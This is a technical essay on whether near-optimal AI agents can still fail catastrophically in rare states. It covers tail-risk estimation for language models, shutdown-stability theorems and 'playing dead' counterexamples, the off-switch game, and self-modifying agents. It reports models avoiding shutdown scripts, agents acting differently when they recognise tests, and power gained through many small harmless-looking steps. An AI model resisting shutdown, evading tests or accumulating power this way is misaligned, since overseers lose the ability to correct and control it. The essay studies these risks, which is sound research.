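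Training can also make states rare. In one of Kakade and Langford's examples, an agent at first spends 20% of its time in one of two states. As it learns to stay in the other, that share falls as low as one in ten million. The agent then gets almost no experience of the first state, so its average reward stops improving for a long time. They describe average return as "insensitive to policy improvement at unlikely states", although an agent may need such improvement to become nearly optimal.

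Their remedy is to start the agent in a wider range of states during training, and they bound how far short of optimal it can still fall. Suppose the best single change of action would gain the agent less than ε per step, averaged over the states it visits. Its total shortfall per step is then at most ε/(1 − γ) times the largest ratio, across states, of how often an optimal policy visits a state to how often the agent does. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.00001, the bound is 0.001 if the two visit every state equally often. If an optimal policy visits some state a million times as often, the bound is 1,000, which is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1 because the shortfall per step can't exceed 1 anyway.

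### When higher stakes tighten the bound

An agent may fail only some of the times it reaches a rare state. If it fails there with probability q, its average loss is p × q × Δ, so q can be at most ε/(p × Δ). The table keeps p at one in a million and ε at 0.001.

| Loss from one failure | Highest failure rate at the rare state |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

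Near-optimality is therefore much more informative when the reward function makes seizing control a million times worse than an ordinary episode is good. An agent within 0.001 of optimal would then seize control at most once in every thousand opportunities.

However, this bound applies to the agent's true average, which weights the rare state by its probability. A measured average includes the state only if it comes up. Raising the loss from 1,000 to 1,000,000 lowers the true score of an agent that always fails in that state from 0.999 to 0, but there is still a 99% chance that its measured score over 10,000 episodes is 1. Training has the same weakness, because the learning algorithm adjusts the agent using only the episodes that occur, and a larger loss doesn't make the rare state appear any sooner.

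### What clean tests rule out

If an agent fails in a fraction q of trials, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − q)^n. This probability falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, so n trials without a failure exclude, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n. For example, 10,000 such trials exclude only rates above about 3 in 10,000, and ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million trials.

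When failures can cause very large losses, 10,000 trials without a failure don't even establish that an agent is nearly optimal on average. An agent could pass all of them and still have a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. If it loses 1,000 each time it fails, its average loss is 0.3 per episode, which is 30% of a normal return of 1.

Testers learn much more from the same number of trials if they can put the agent into the rare state. After 10,000 trials there without a failure, they could conclude that it fails at most 0.03% of the time in that state. If it reaches the state once in a million episodes, it fails there in at most 3 episodes in 10 billion. But testers have to know which state to set up, and the agent must not behave differently because it recognizes a test.

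In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) try to avoid both problems by using real conversations. They take the opening of a ChatGPT conversation with an earlier model and have the new model write the next reply. Their predictions cover 20 kinds of misbehavior, from sexual content to deceiving users about tool use. They expected to detect any new kind that occurred in more than 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic, which is the rate the 3/n rule gives for 100,000 conversations without it.

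The new model also seemed to treat simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones, which makes the results more credible. But the method simulates only one reply at a time, and the main analysis leaves out traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A chance to gain power would be more likely to arise in long tasks like those Codex does than in a single chat reply.

Checking one answer per query can also miss many failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its single most predictable answer. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers per request, it complied at least once for 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

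Some of that rise may come from the automated judge that labeled the answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to produce at least one harmful answer. Rare outputs still matter at scale, because a model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output per query would produce one a day on average if it answered a million queries a day.

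### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Testers can use importance sampling to estimate much lower failure rates than the 3/n rule allows. They make failures more common in testing, then correct for the change. Suppose a single input triggers a failure and has a one-in-a-million chance of being drawn. A tester draws instead from a modified distribution in which that input makes up half of all draws, and weights each failure by the input's ordinary probability divided by its modified one, 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002. About half the draws contribute this weight and the rest contribute zero, so the average is about one in a million, the true failure rate.

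Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating such probabilities on models with one, two and four layers, far smaller than commercial ones. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token (a word or part of one) as the most likely to come next. They ran the models on about 4 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, and picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could then run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would usually miss the event.

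Importance sampling worked best, but it has to find inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton give the extreme case of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. No search would find an input that produces a given hash, but that hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the hashes as random.

They therefore also tried to extrapolate from the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each input. One method splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real samples into about 4 billion synthetic ones. It did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. Extra samples helped only up to a point, because the two parts were not independent.

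Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use another kind of extrapolation. They estimate the probability that each test query will produce some unwanted behavior, then fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to larger numbers of queries. They assume that the exponent of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. The riskiest of 10,000 should then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%.

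This is the work closest to the subject of the power-seeking theorems. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, generated 100,000 system prompts, instructions that set a model up for a particular job such as sales or medical advice. They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions with two possible answers, one of which would have the model gain power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere.

Jones and colleagues used small sets of prompts, none of which had led the model to favor such an answer, to forecast how often prompts in a larger set would do so. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test queries. The researchers caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions might not match its behavior in open-ended situations.

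Other researchers extended these ideas to larger models in 2026. Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to a model's answers to a single query, altering its activations so that it gives harmful answers more often. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a way to learn which inputs a model tends to fail on and sample those inputs more often.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare behavior using only a model's responses. They take the worst tenth of a batch of prompts, generate variations at least as bad, and repeat until they reach the behavior. If they do this twice and 30% of the final batch shows the behavior, they estimate its probability as 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language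 Models*, apply a related idea while a model is still writing, by sampling more continuations of partial answers that seem to be heading toward the rare event.

| Source | What it estimates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Probability of one token in a four-layer model, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ | Typical error of a factor of 5 with the best method, against 14 for a constant guess |
| Jones and colleagues | Highest risk among 90,000 misuse queries, from 900 | Within a factor of 10 in 86% of forecasts |
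| Angell and colleagues | Probability of a harmful answer to one query, around 10⁻⁴ | Matches ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* | Error rates of about 0.01% to 0.1% | Relative standard error of about 1% |
| Eshra and colleagues | Probability of extremely long or repetitive output | Average estimate inside the 95% interval from ordinary sampling in all four comparisons |
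| Williams and colleagues | Misbehavior rates in ChatGPT after release | Generally within a factor of 2 to 5, but 21 times too low in the worst case for GPT-5.4 |

The figures for Wu and Hilton somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's raw estimates using other tokens whose true probabilities they already knew. A developer facing an unmeasured risk would have no such probabilities to use. Overall, Williams and colleagues' forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they were better for the kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed substantially.

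A larger problem is that each estimate depends on the distribution of inputs. Eshra and colleagues drew prompts for NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 from two artificial distributions. The model wrote at least 20,000 tokens in response to 55% of prompts from one and 0.9% from the other. They conclude that such figures can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often a behavior occurs in real use. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a query can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution.

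The probability p in p × Δ therefore depends on both the agent and its surroundings. An agent that never gets a chance to gain power in one deployment might get one every day in another, so an estimate of p from the first deployment would be almost useless for the second.

Extrapolation also assumes that unwanted behavior becomes gradually more likely as inputs approach the dangerous ones. If an agent behaved well until it recognized a real opportunity, testers would have no rising trend to extrapolate. Wu and Hilton discuss a similar case, a model that looks for signs of whether it is still in training. They suggest testing it on a distribution broad enough to give every possible real input some probability, and estimating how likely a catastrophic output is under that distribution. Doing this for a large model would require methods well beyond the ones they tested, which handle only single-token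 outputs and inputs whose tokens are independent.

### Superhuman play and large failures

Research on the board game Go shows that an agent can be far better than any human on average and still have large, exploitable failures. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to play against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, by luring it into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. The same attack worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

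KataGo can be very strong on average and still suffer these losses because its ordinary opponents rarely produce the positions in which it blunders. An opponent who steers toward those positions raises p from almost 0 to almost 1. The agent that loses 1,000 in one episode in a million is vulnerable in the same way. If an adversary raised the frequency of the rare state to one episode in a hundred, the agent's average return would fall from 0.999 to −9.

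Repairs have been only partly successful. Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against their attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) covers three defenses, one of which replaces the type of neural network that KataGo uses. An adversary beat a defended program with a slight variation on the original strategy, after additional training that took 8% of the computing power spent on the defense. This happened even though Go should be a favorable case for defense, since the programs are much stronger than people and players already expect opponents to look for weaknesses.

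These are failures of skill, since KataGo was still playing to win. The results give no reason to expect that an agent's errors in rare states would favor gaining power, and an agent with similar weaknesses might equally fail in an attempt to gain power. The Go results do show that an agent with excellent average performance can still have very large losses, and that someone who looks for them can find them.

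Average performance can also leave open which of many possible agents a developer gets. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on test data from the training setting. These models can behave quite differently when used in other settings.

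Many policies that behave differently in rare states can all be near-optimal. Suppose there are 20 rare states, each of which comes up in one episode in a million and offers two actions, with a loss of 10 for the wrong one. An agent that chooses wrongly in all 20 loses only 0.0002 per episode on average. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to behave in those states, and all of them score at least 99.98% of optimal. The score therefore doesn't determine which one training produces. That depends on how the agent generalizes to unfamiliar situations, as it did for the CoinRun agent that kept running to the end of the level.

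### Low-stakes and high-stakes decisions

Rare failures are easier to tolerate when no single decision can do much harm. In *Low-stakes alignment*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses this idea to separate finding a good objective for a model from making sure the model robustly pursues it. He focuses on finding the objective in low-stakes settings, where developers can keep retraining the model on recent data and good average performance is enough. Worst-case guarantees become necessary only when a few bad decisions could do lasting harm.

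A set of personal notes titled *low vs high stakes alignment* makes the idea more precise. Developers train and deploy the model continually, with a delay of perhaps one to three months before new data can influence training. The harm from an action is the utility lost if the AI takes it once and behaves well afterward, and the low-stakes setting bounds this harm. This definition of harm is close to the definition of loss in the performance difference lemma.

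The size of that limit matters a lot. Suppose a model makes a million decisions a day, each normally worth 1, and one in a thousand involves a new kind of situation. The model fails every time until retraining fixes the problem after 90 days. If each failure loses 1, the model loses 90,000 out of 90 million over that period, or 0.1%. If each failure loses 1,000, the failures cancel out everything the model gained. If one failure lets the model prevent further retraining, the losses continue after 90 days.

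Seizing lasting control would be a failure of that last kind. The power-seeking theorems are most useful for irreversible choices like this one, where an agent's average record is least informative.

Whether Christiano's division helps depends partly on where the danger lies. Someone who mainly fears that a model will learn a different goal from the one its developers intended, and will act on it only when the situation changes, could object that the low-stakes setting assumes away the hardest part of the problem. A defender could reply that the division organizes research and doesn't imply that real deployments are low-stakes. Solving the low-stakes case would still leave the problem of robustness.

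A limit on the harm from each action also does not limit the total harm from many actions. The notes define an action's harm on the assumption that the AI behaves well afterward, so a thousand actions that each do 1 unit of harm satisfy the limit but do 1,000 units in total. An agent could gain a great deal of power this way, through purchases and access permissions that each look harmless. Retraining would interrupt the process only if it happened soon enough and someone recognized the pattern in the data. Many copies of the same model could also make the same mistake at once, so a failure that does little harm in one copy might do a great deal across all of them.

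Where worst-case guarantees seem unattainable, as they have so far in Go, developers can try to reduce Δ instead. If a person must approve every irreversible action, the only loss when an agent wrongly tries to take control is the time it takes to refuse. The decision is then low-stakes, and an agent that makes the attempt in one episode in a million does little damage. This protection depends on whether developers identify the irreversible actions in advance, whether the agent can bypass the approval step, and whether the person judges correctly in a situation that almost never arises.

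## Whether near-optimal agents keep accepting shutdown when the setting changes

Human control protects against rare failures only if the agent still accepts it outside the test environment. Gunter and colleagues study when an agent that reliably shuts down in one MDP will also shut down in a similar one. Their result for near-optimal agents covers environments where shutting down is the best strategy, while the power-seeking theorems concern environments where it usually isn't.

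Suppose an agent gets a reward of −1 for every step it keeps running and 0 once it has shut down. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, running forever gives a return of −10. An agent that shuts down with probability p at each step falls short of the optimal return of 0 by (1 − p)/(0.1 + 0.9p), so the allowed shortfall ε limits how long it can take to shut down on average.

| Allowed shortfall (ε) | Lowest chance of shutdown per step | Longest expected time to shutdown |
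|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 2.1 steps |
| 5 | 9.1% | 11 steps |
| 9 | 1.1% | 91 steps |
| 10 | 0 | No limit |

Gunter and colleagues call an MDP (N, ε)-safe if every ε-optimal policy reaches shutdown within N expected steps from any starting state. This example is (11, 5)-safe.

### The distance between two environments

To compare environments, Gunter and colleagues use the bisimulation distance. Two states are close if every action earns a similar reward in both and leads to states that are also close:

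d(s, t) = max over actions a of [c_R × |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + c_T × W(P(s, a), P(t, a))].

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s, a) is the probability distribution over next states. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving probability m between two states takes work equal to m times the distance between them. The weights c_R and c_T are positive and add up to 1, and c_T is at least γ. The formula defines the distance in terms of itself, but it has only one solution, because c_T is below 1 and so recalculating it repeatedly from any starting guess converges to the same answer.

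In the four-door building, an agent can stay in the workshop for a reward of 0.8 per step or in the yard for 0.7. If γ = c_T = 0.9 and c_R = 0.1, the distance d between the workshop and the yard satisfies d = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9d, so d = 0.1. The same method gives the distance between two hallways that are identical except that the second one's workshop door leads to the library 1% of the time. Matching their distributions means moving 1% of the probability from the workshop to the library, a distance of 0.6, so the hallways are 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.0054 apart.

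The same formula compares states in different MDPs. The distance between two MDPs is the largest distance from any state in either one to its closest counterpart in the other. A copy of the building with two identical workshops is therefore at distance zero from the original.

The distance is strict because it compares states across every action, including ones no sensible agent would take. It also depends on the scale of the rewards, so doubling every reward in one of two identical environments makes the distance between them nonzero without changing what an optimal agent does.

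### What the stability theorem guarantees

Theorem 5.7 shows that if an MDP is (N, ε)-safe, then there is some δ between 0 and 1 such that every MDP within distance δ of it is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe, provided that no other state in the new MDP is within √δ of a shutdown state. In the example, every agent within 5 of optimal shuts down within 11 expected steps. In a close enough environment, every agent within 2.5 of optimal shuts down within 12.

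Because close environments have close values, the proof shows that a policy within ε/2 of optimal in the new environment corresponds to one within ε of optimal in the old environment. The condition on look-alike states limits how much any transition probability can change. If states are at least √δ apart, moving probability m between them adds at least m√δ to the transport distance. That distance can total only about δ, so m can be at most about √δ. Small enough changes in these probabilities add at most one step to the expected time.

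δ must be smaller when N is larger. If an agent shuts down with probability 1/N at each step, lowering that probability by 1/(N(N + 1)) raises the expected time until shutdown from N to N + 1 steps. This reduction is 0.76 percentage points when N is 11, but about one in a million when N is 1,000. Since the proof only limits changes in the probability to √δ, δ can be at most about 0.00006 when N is 11 and 10⁻¹² when N is 1,000. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the tolerable change may be too small to be useful.

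The theorem requires agents to be within ε of optimal at every state, and tests on typical inputs do not show this. If an agent shuts down promptly in all but one in a million runs, and never shuts down in that one, it loses almost nothing on average, but its expected time to shutdown is infinite.

The agent must also be near-optimal in the new environment, for a reward function that developers know. An agent that learned a different goal in training may not be near-optimal for that function. Gunter and colleagues suggest that the theorem could apply to systems that keep learning after release, or to agents with a known objective that favors shutdown, even if that objective doesn't reflect human values.

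Checking the distance also takes a lot of computation. For two environments with 1,000 states each and random transitions, the worst-case formula gives roughly 10¹⁶ operations per action, not counting the extra work needed for accuracy. With deterministic transitions, it gives about a million.

### Playing dead

Without the condition on look-alikes, an arbitrarily small change can make the theorem fail. Gunter and colleagues show this by adding a "playing dead" state to a safe MDP in which shutdown earns 0 forever. In the new state, one action earns a tiny reward q per step and returns the agent to an ordinary state with probability q. Every other action earns 0 and keeps the agent where it is.

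If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9 and q is 0.001, the new state is within about 0.01 of true shutdown. An agent that keeps taking the escape action hibernates for 1,000 steps on average. Shrinking q can bring the new state arbitrarily close to true shutdown, but it also lengthens the hibernation.

Gunter and colleagues then redirect every transition that led to shutdown so that it leads to the look-alike instead. After this change, no policy can reach shutdown from another state, even if the agent's only goal is to shut down. Their conclusion that no nearly optimal policy ever reaches shutdown is therefore true, but it has little to do with near-optimality.

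The policy affects only what happens in standby. An agent that never takes the escape action stays there forever, which is about as safe as being off. Suppose escaping leads to a state worth 5. Always taking the escape action is then worth 0.001 × (1 + 0.9 × 5)/(1 − 0.9 × 0.999), so an agent that stays in standby loses only about 0.055. The construction requires q to be below (1 − γ)ε/(10|S|), where |S| is the number of original states. With q = 0.001, γ = 0.9 and five states, ε must be above 0.5, so an agent can stay in standby forever and still be within ε of optimal. The proof's claim that nearly optimal agents keep returning to ordinary states holds only for agents much closer to optimal than ε.

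In a variation of this example, the agent's policy causes the failure to shut down. Suppose the last room has two buttons that both shut the agent down, and the change redirects only one of them to the look-alike. The environments are still within about 0.01 of each other, and the agent can still shut down by pressing the other button. An optimal agent never does, because the redirected button gives it 0.055 and shutdown gives it 0. An agent within 0.5 of optimal may press either one. The theorem therefore needs its condition on look-alikes even when the agent could shut down.

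Developers would have to check that nothing resembling shutdown lets the agent restart. They can't rely on the distance alone, because it reflects the agent's rewards and not the harm to people if the agent restarts.

The definition of safety can also be too lenient. Adding a 1/N chance of shutdown to every transition makes any MDP safe by this definition, even if N is a million. An agent also counts as safe if it resists shutdown for a while and does harm in the meantime, as long as it eventually shuts down.

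### Fixed policies such as language models

Language models have no known reward function that they nearly maximize, so Gunter and colleagues prove a separate result for them about a single fixed policy. A state consists of an embedding, which is the numbers that one of the model's layers computes from its input, plus facts about the world that the model can't see. An action is an output token. Safety is the probability that a run from the usual starting states eventually reaches shutdown, and testers can estimate it by running the model many times.

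The policy must be smooth, meaning that a small shift in the embedding changes the output probabilities by at most b times the shift. The size of a change to the environment is then

½ × |S| × b × (total shift in embeddings) + (total change in transition probabilities).

For small enough changes, the probability of shutdown falls by at most B times the size of the change. If there is one shutdown state and the model shuts down with probability p at each step, B = (1/p)(1 + 1/p). For p = 0.01, B is 10,100, so the bound guarantees a fall of less than one percentage point only if the change is smaller than about one millionth. If there are a million states, b is 1, and every embedding shifts by the same amount, the bound allows each embedding to shift by only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸.

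The bound is stricter than some cases need. If a change diverts a probability of 0.0001 from shutdown to a trap at every step, the chance of eventual shutdown falls by 0.0001/0.01, or one percentage point. The size of that change is 0.0002, about 200 times what the bound allows. Playing dead is also less of a threat here, because redirecting a route from shutdown to a look-alike moves all of the route's probability, which is a large change under this measure however similar the two destinations are.

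Experiments suggest that language models' acceptance of shutdown can change sharply with wording. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to shut down.

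Thorstad takes this as weak evidence that models resist when the request and the reasons for it are clear. It also bears on the stability result, because one added instruction moved GPT-5's rate by at least 88 points. Either such an instruction shifts the embeddings a long way or the model responds sharply to small shifts, and either way the theorem would guarantee little about a deployment with different prompts. Gunter and colleagues expect stability to become harder to guarantee as models improve, because a model that better distinguishes tests from deployment will have embeddings that are further apart in the two settings. Developers can at least measure how far apart those embeddings are.

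### When the agent has the wrong model of what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies whether an agent obeys a request to shut down at the moment it receives one, which neither stability result covers. The robot in the game tries to maximize a human's utility but is unsure what the human wants. It has three options: act without asking, which gives the human a utility of U; switch itself off, which gives 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

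Theorem 1 assumes that the human is rational and allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting is then never worse for the robot than its best alternative. Its advantage over that alternative is the smaller of two quantities:

- P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], the good that the robot would forgo by switching itself off
- P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0], the harm that it would risk by acting without asking

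The advantage is strictly positive if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The paper assumes that the robot's beliefs match the true distribution of U, and leaves the effects of a wrong model to future work.

If the robot disables the switch, it loses the advantage of waiting, which shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. Suppose the action is worth 10 if good and −20 if bad, and the human decides wrongly at some fixed rate.

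| Robot's probability that the action is bad | Advantage of waiting for a rational human | Human error rate above which the robot doesn't wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 18% |
| 1% | 0.2 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.2% |

In the last row, a robot within 0.1 of optimal could disable its switch even if the human never made mistakes.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) proves a related result for a robot that receives a series of orders. If the robot learns from these orders using a correct model of the human, acting on its updated beliefs is on average at least as good for the human as blind obedience.

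*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of what can happen when the model is wrong. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot learns the human's goals from the human's behavior. In the example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. A safe action is worth 1, and shutdown is worth 0. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code, so it computes the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

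The faulty robot assigns the risky action a value of either 2 or 54. Both are better than shutdown, so learning θ from the human's orders can't give it a reason to stop. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, it ignores the order to shut down and the human loses 50. Even if every other case gave the human the maximum of 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6, so no strategy gives the human a positive expected result.

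The small coding error has a large effect because it overstates the value of the risky action by 104 when θ is 1. The faulty robot is optimal for its own reward function but scores 51 below the optimum for the human's. An error that raised the estimate from −50 to only −10 would still leave the robot with a reason to obey.

The robot's certainty also matters. Suppose it gave a 1% probability to the correct formula and expected the human to order shutdown by mistake 0.5% of the time. A shutdown order would then raise its probability that the risky action is worth −50 to about one half. Otherwise the action is worth about 28 on average, so the robot would obey. In this example, the robot would obey as long as it initially gave the correct formula a probability above about 0.6%. Carey replies to proposals of this kind that the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter,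 and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable.

Programmers could instead hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders. The human can then order the safe action first and shut down any robot that takes the risky one, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can avoid the state where the button works, it will. Rewarding the robot as much for shutting down as it expects to get by continuing only partly removes this incentive. The robot is then indifferent, so a tiny gain or loss from avoiding the button determines whether it does. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that the robot has no incentive to remove, even when the rest of its model is wrong.

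Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the robot a separate goal of waiting for the human and weights it so heavily that no gain in usefulness can outweigh it. Suppose the robot falls short of the best achievable weighted total by at most ε₁, and its learned version of that total is wrong by at most ε₂ for every possible course of events. In a single round, the probability that it bypasses the human, switches itself off, lies or takes an action that reduces future options is then at most C(ε₁ + 4ε₂), where C is the sum of the reciprocals of three margins set by the weights. With margins of 10, 5 and 2, C is 0.8, so if both errors are 0.01, the bound is 4%. A sign error like the one in Carey's example would violate the condition on ε₂ even if it affected only situations that never came up in training.

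## Small errors that accumulate into large departures

The playing-dead example shows that a tiny change in the environment can reverse what a nearly optimal agent does. An agent's own small errors can have a similar effect in an environment that never changes. Each error can alter the situation in which the agent, or someone else, makes the next decision. An error that would have caused only a tiny loss in the old situation may then cause a large loss in the new one.

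### Agents that rewrite themselves

An agent that can edit its own code might change its goals. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a rational agent would avoid this, because it is more likely to achieve its current goals if its future self shares them. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned this argument into a theorem. At every step, the paper's agent chooses an action in the world and the policy it will follow from the next step on. Its choice of policy does not directly affect its rewards or what it observes.

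Whether this freedom does harm depends on how the agent evaluates the future. One of their examples is an agent that earns reward for winning chess games and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. If it judges the future by the utility function it will have then, it makes the change, because every future will score 1. If it doesn't foresee that a new policy would change its actions, it is indifferent to modifying itself and may damage itself by accident. If it foresees the effects and judges them by its current utility function, it declines, because its future self would win fewer games.

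Theorem 16 covers agents that foresee the effects of changing their policy and judge those effects by their current utility function. If such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by the original utility function, at least in the situations the agent actually reaches. The same agent would resist its designers if they tried to correct a badly chosen utility function.

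The theorem requires exact optimality. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if the agent is only within ε of optimal when it starts. Rewards in their model lie between 0 and 1. Because of discounting, an agent that will lose δ from step t onward has lost only γ^(t−1)δ from its initial point of view. Being within ε of optimal at the start therefore allows a loss at step t of up to

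min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)),

averaged over the situations the agent might be in by then. The second term is the most that any agent can lose. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the limit rises as follows.

| Step | Most the agent can lose from that step on (maximum 10) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 21 | 0.08 |
| 41 | 0.68 |
| 61 | 5.6 |
| 67 | 10 |

An agent can come close to this limit. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent earns 1 per step for 66 steps, then switches to a policy that earns 0 forever. The switch reduces its discounted return from the start by 0.9^66 × 10, or a little under 0.01. With γ = 0.99, the agent would have to behave well for 917 steps before the same switch reduced its return by less than 0.01, so heavier discounting allows the switch to happen earlier. The margin for the property "still pursues its original goal at step t" is multiplied by γ at every step.

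Because the limit is an average, the damage can also come early. With the same numbers, the agent could follow a policy that earns nothing from the second step on if it makes a one-in-a-thousand observation. This lowers its average return by only 0.001 × 9 = 0.009.

This does not strictly require self-modification, since a fixed policy that is near-optimal only when evaluated from the start could contain the same switch at step 67. Tětek and colleagues compare their agent with one that cannot modify itself and is ε-optimal in every situation, so it never loses more than ε. Self-modification matters because an agent may later adopt policies that are not ε-optimal in every situation.

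How bad this is depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers really care 0.9 times as much about each successive step, a disaster at step 67 hardly matters to them. Tětek and colleagues think designers are more likely to discount for practical reasons, such as making planning tractable, while still caring about the long run.

Mistaken knowledge does not cause the same deterioration. An agent that perfectly optimizes a slightly wrong utility function will reject any change that makes it worse by that function, so its decisions stay as good as they were. If its utility function is off by at most 0.01 per step and γ is 0.9, it loses at most 0.2 out of 10, however long it runs. If instead its probabilities for the next observation are off by at most 0.01, it loses at most 1.65.

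A stable loss can still be very large, for example when an agent uses the wrong discount factor. An agent with γ = 0.9 prefers a reward of 1 per step for seven steps and nothing afterward over nothing for seven steps and 1 per step forever after. If the correct γ is 0.99, it has chosen an option worth 6.8 over one worth 93.2.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate this way. They assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time and that nobody can correct it. They also suggest that an agent whose errors are usually small but occasionally large would need a different analysis.

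### Cooperation with a known last round

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

Suppose the same two players play 100 rounds and know when the game will end. In the last round, nothing they do can affect the future, so both defect. They know this in round 99, so cooperating then can't win them anything later, and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so perfectly rational players who expect each other to be rational defect every time, and each ends up with 100.

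Now suppose that each player cooperates until the other defects, and defects from then on. Each gets 300. Against this strategy, either player could get at most 302, by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last. Each player is therefore within 2 of the best response, or 0.02 per round. Players who ignore gains that small can cooperate for the whole game.

Roy Radner introduced this kind of approximate equilibrium in 1980. In *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, he applied it to firms that compete repeatedly by choosing how much to produce. If the firms settle for getting close to their best responses and the industry lasts long enough, they can sustain collusion, so their small errors raise their profits at their customers' expense.

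The change from defection to cooperation is abrupt. If players don't randomize and each tolerates a total less than 1 below its best, they can't cooperate at all, because whoever cooperates last would gain at least 1 by defecting instead. With a tolerance of 2, they can cooperate in every round. These thresholds don't depend on the length of the game, so a tolerance of 2 amounts to 0.02 per round over 100 rounds but only 0.002 over 1,000. Players with any positive tolerance per round can therefore cooperate if the finite game is long enough.

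Requiring near-optimality in every situation keeps a self-modifying agent's behavior from deteriorating, but it does not restore the rational prediction of constant defection in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that at every point, each player must be within 0.02 per remaining round of its best response. Cooperating in the last round would lower a player's payoff by 2, so both players defect there. They can cooperate only while at least 100 rounds remain, when the allowed shortfall is 2 or more. In a game of 1,000 rounds, they can cooperate for the first 901 and defect for the last 99. These small errors have a large effect because one player's willingness to cooperate gives the other a reason to do the same.

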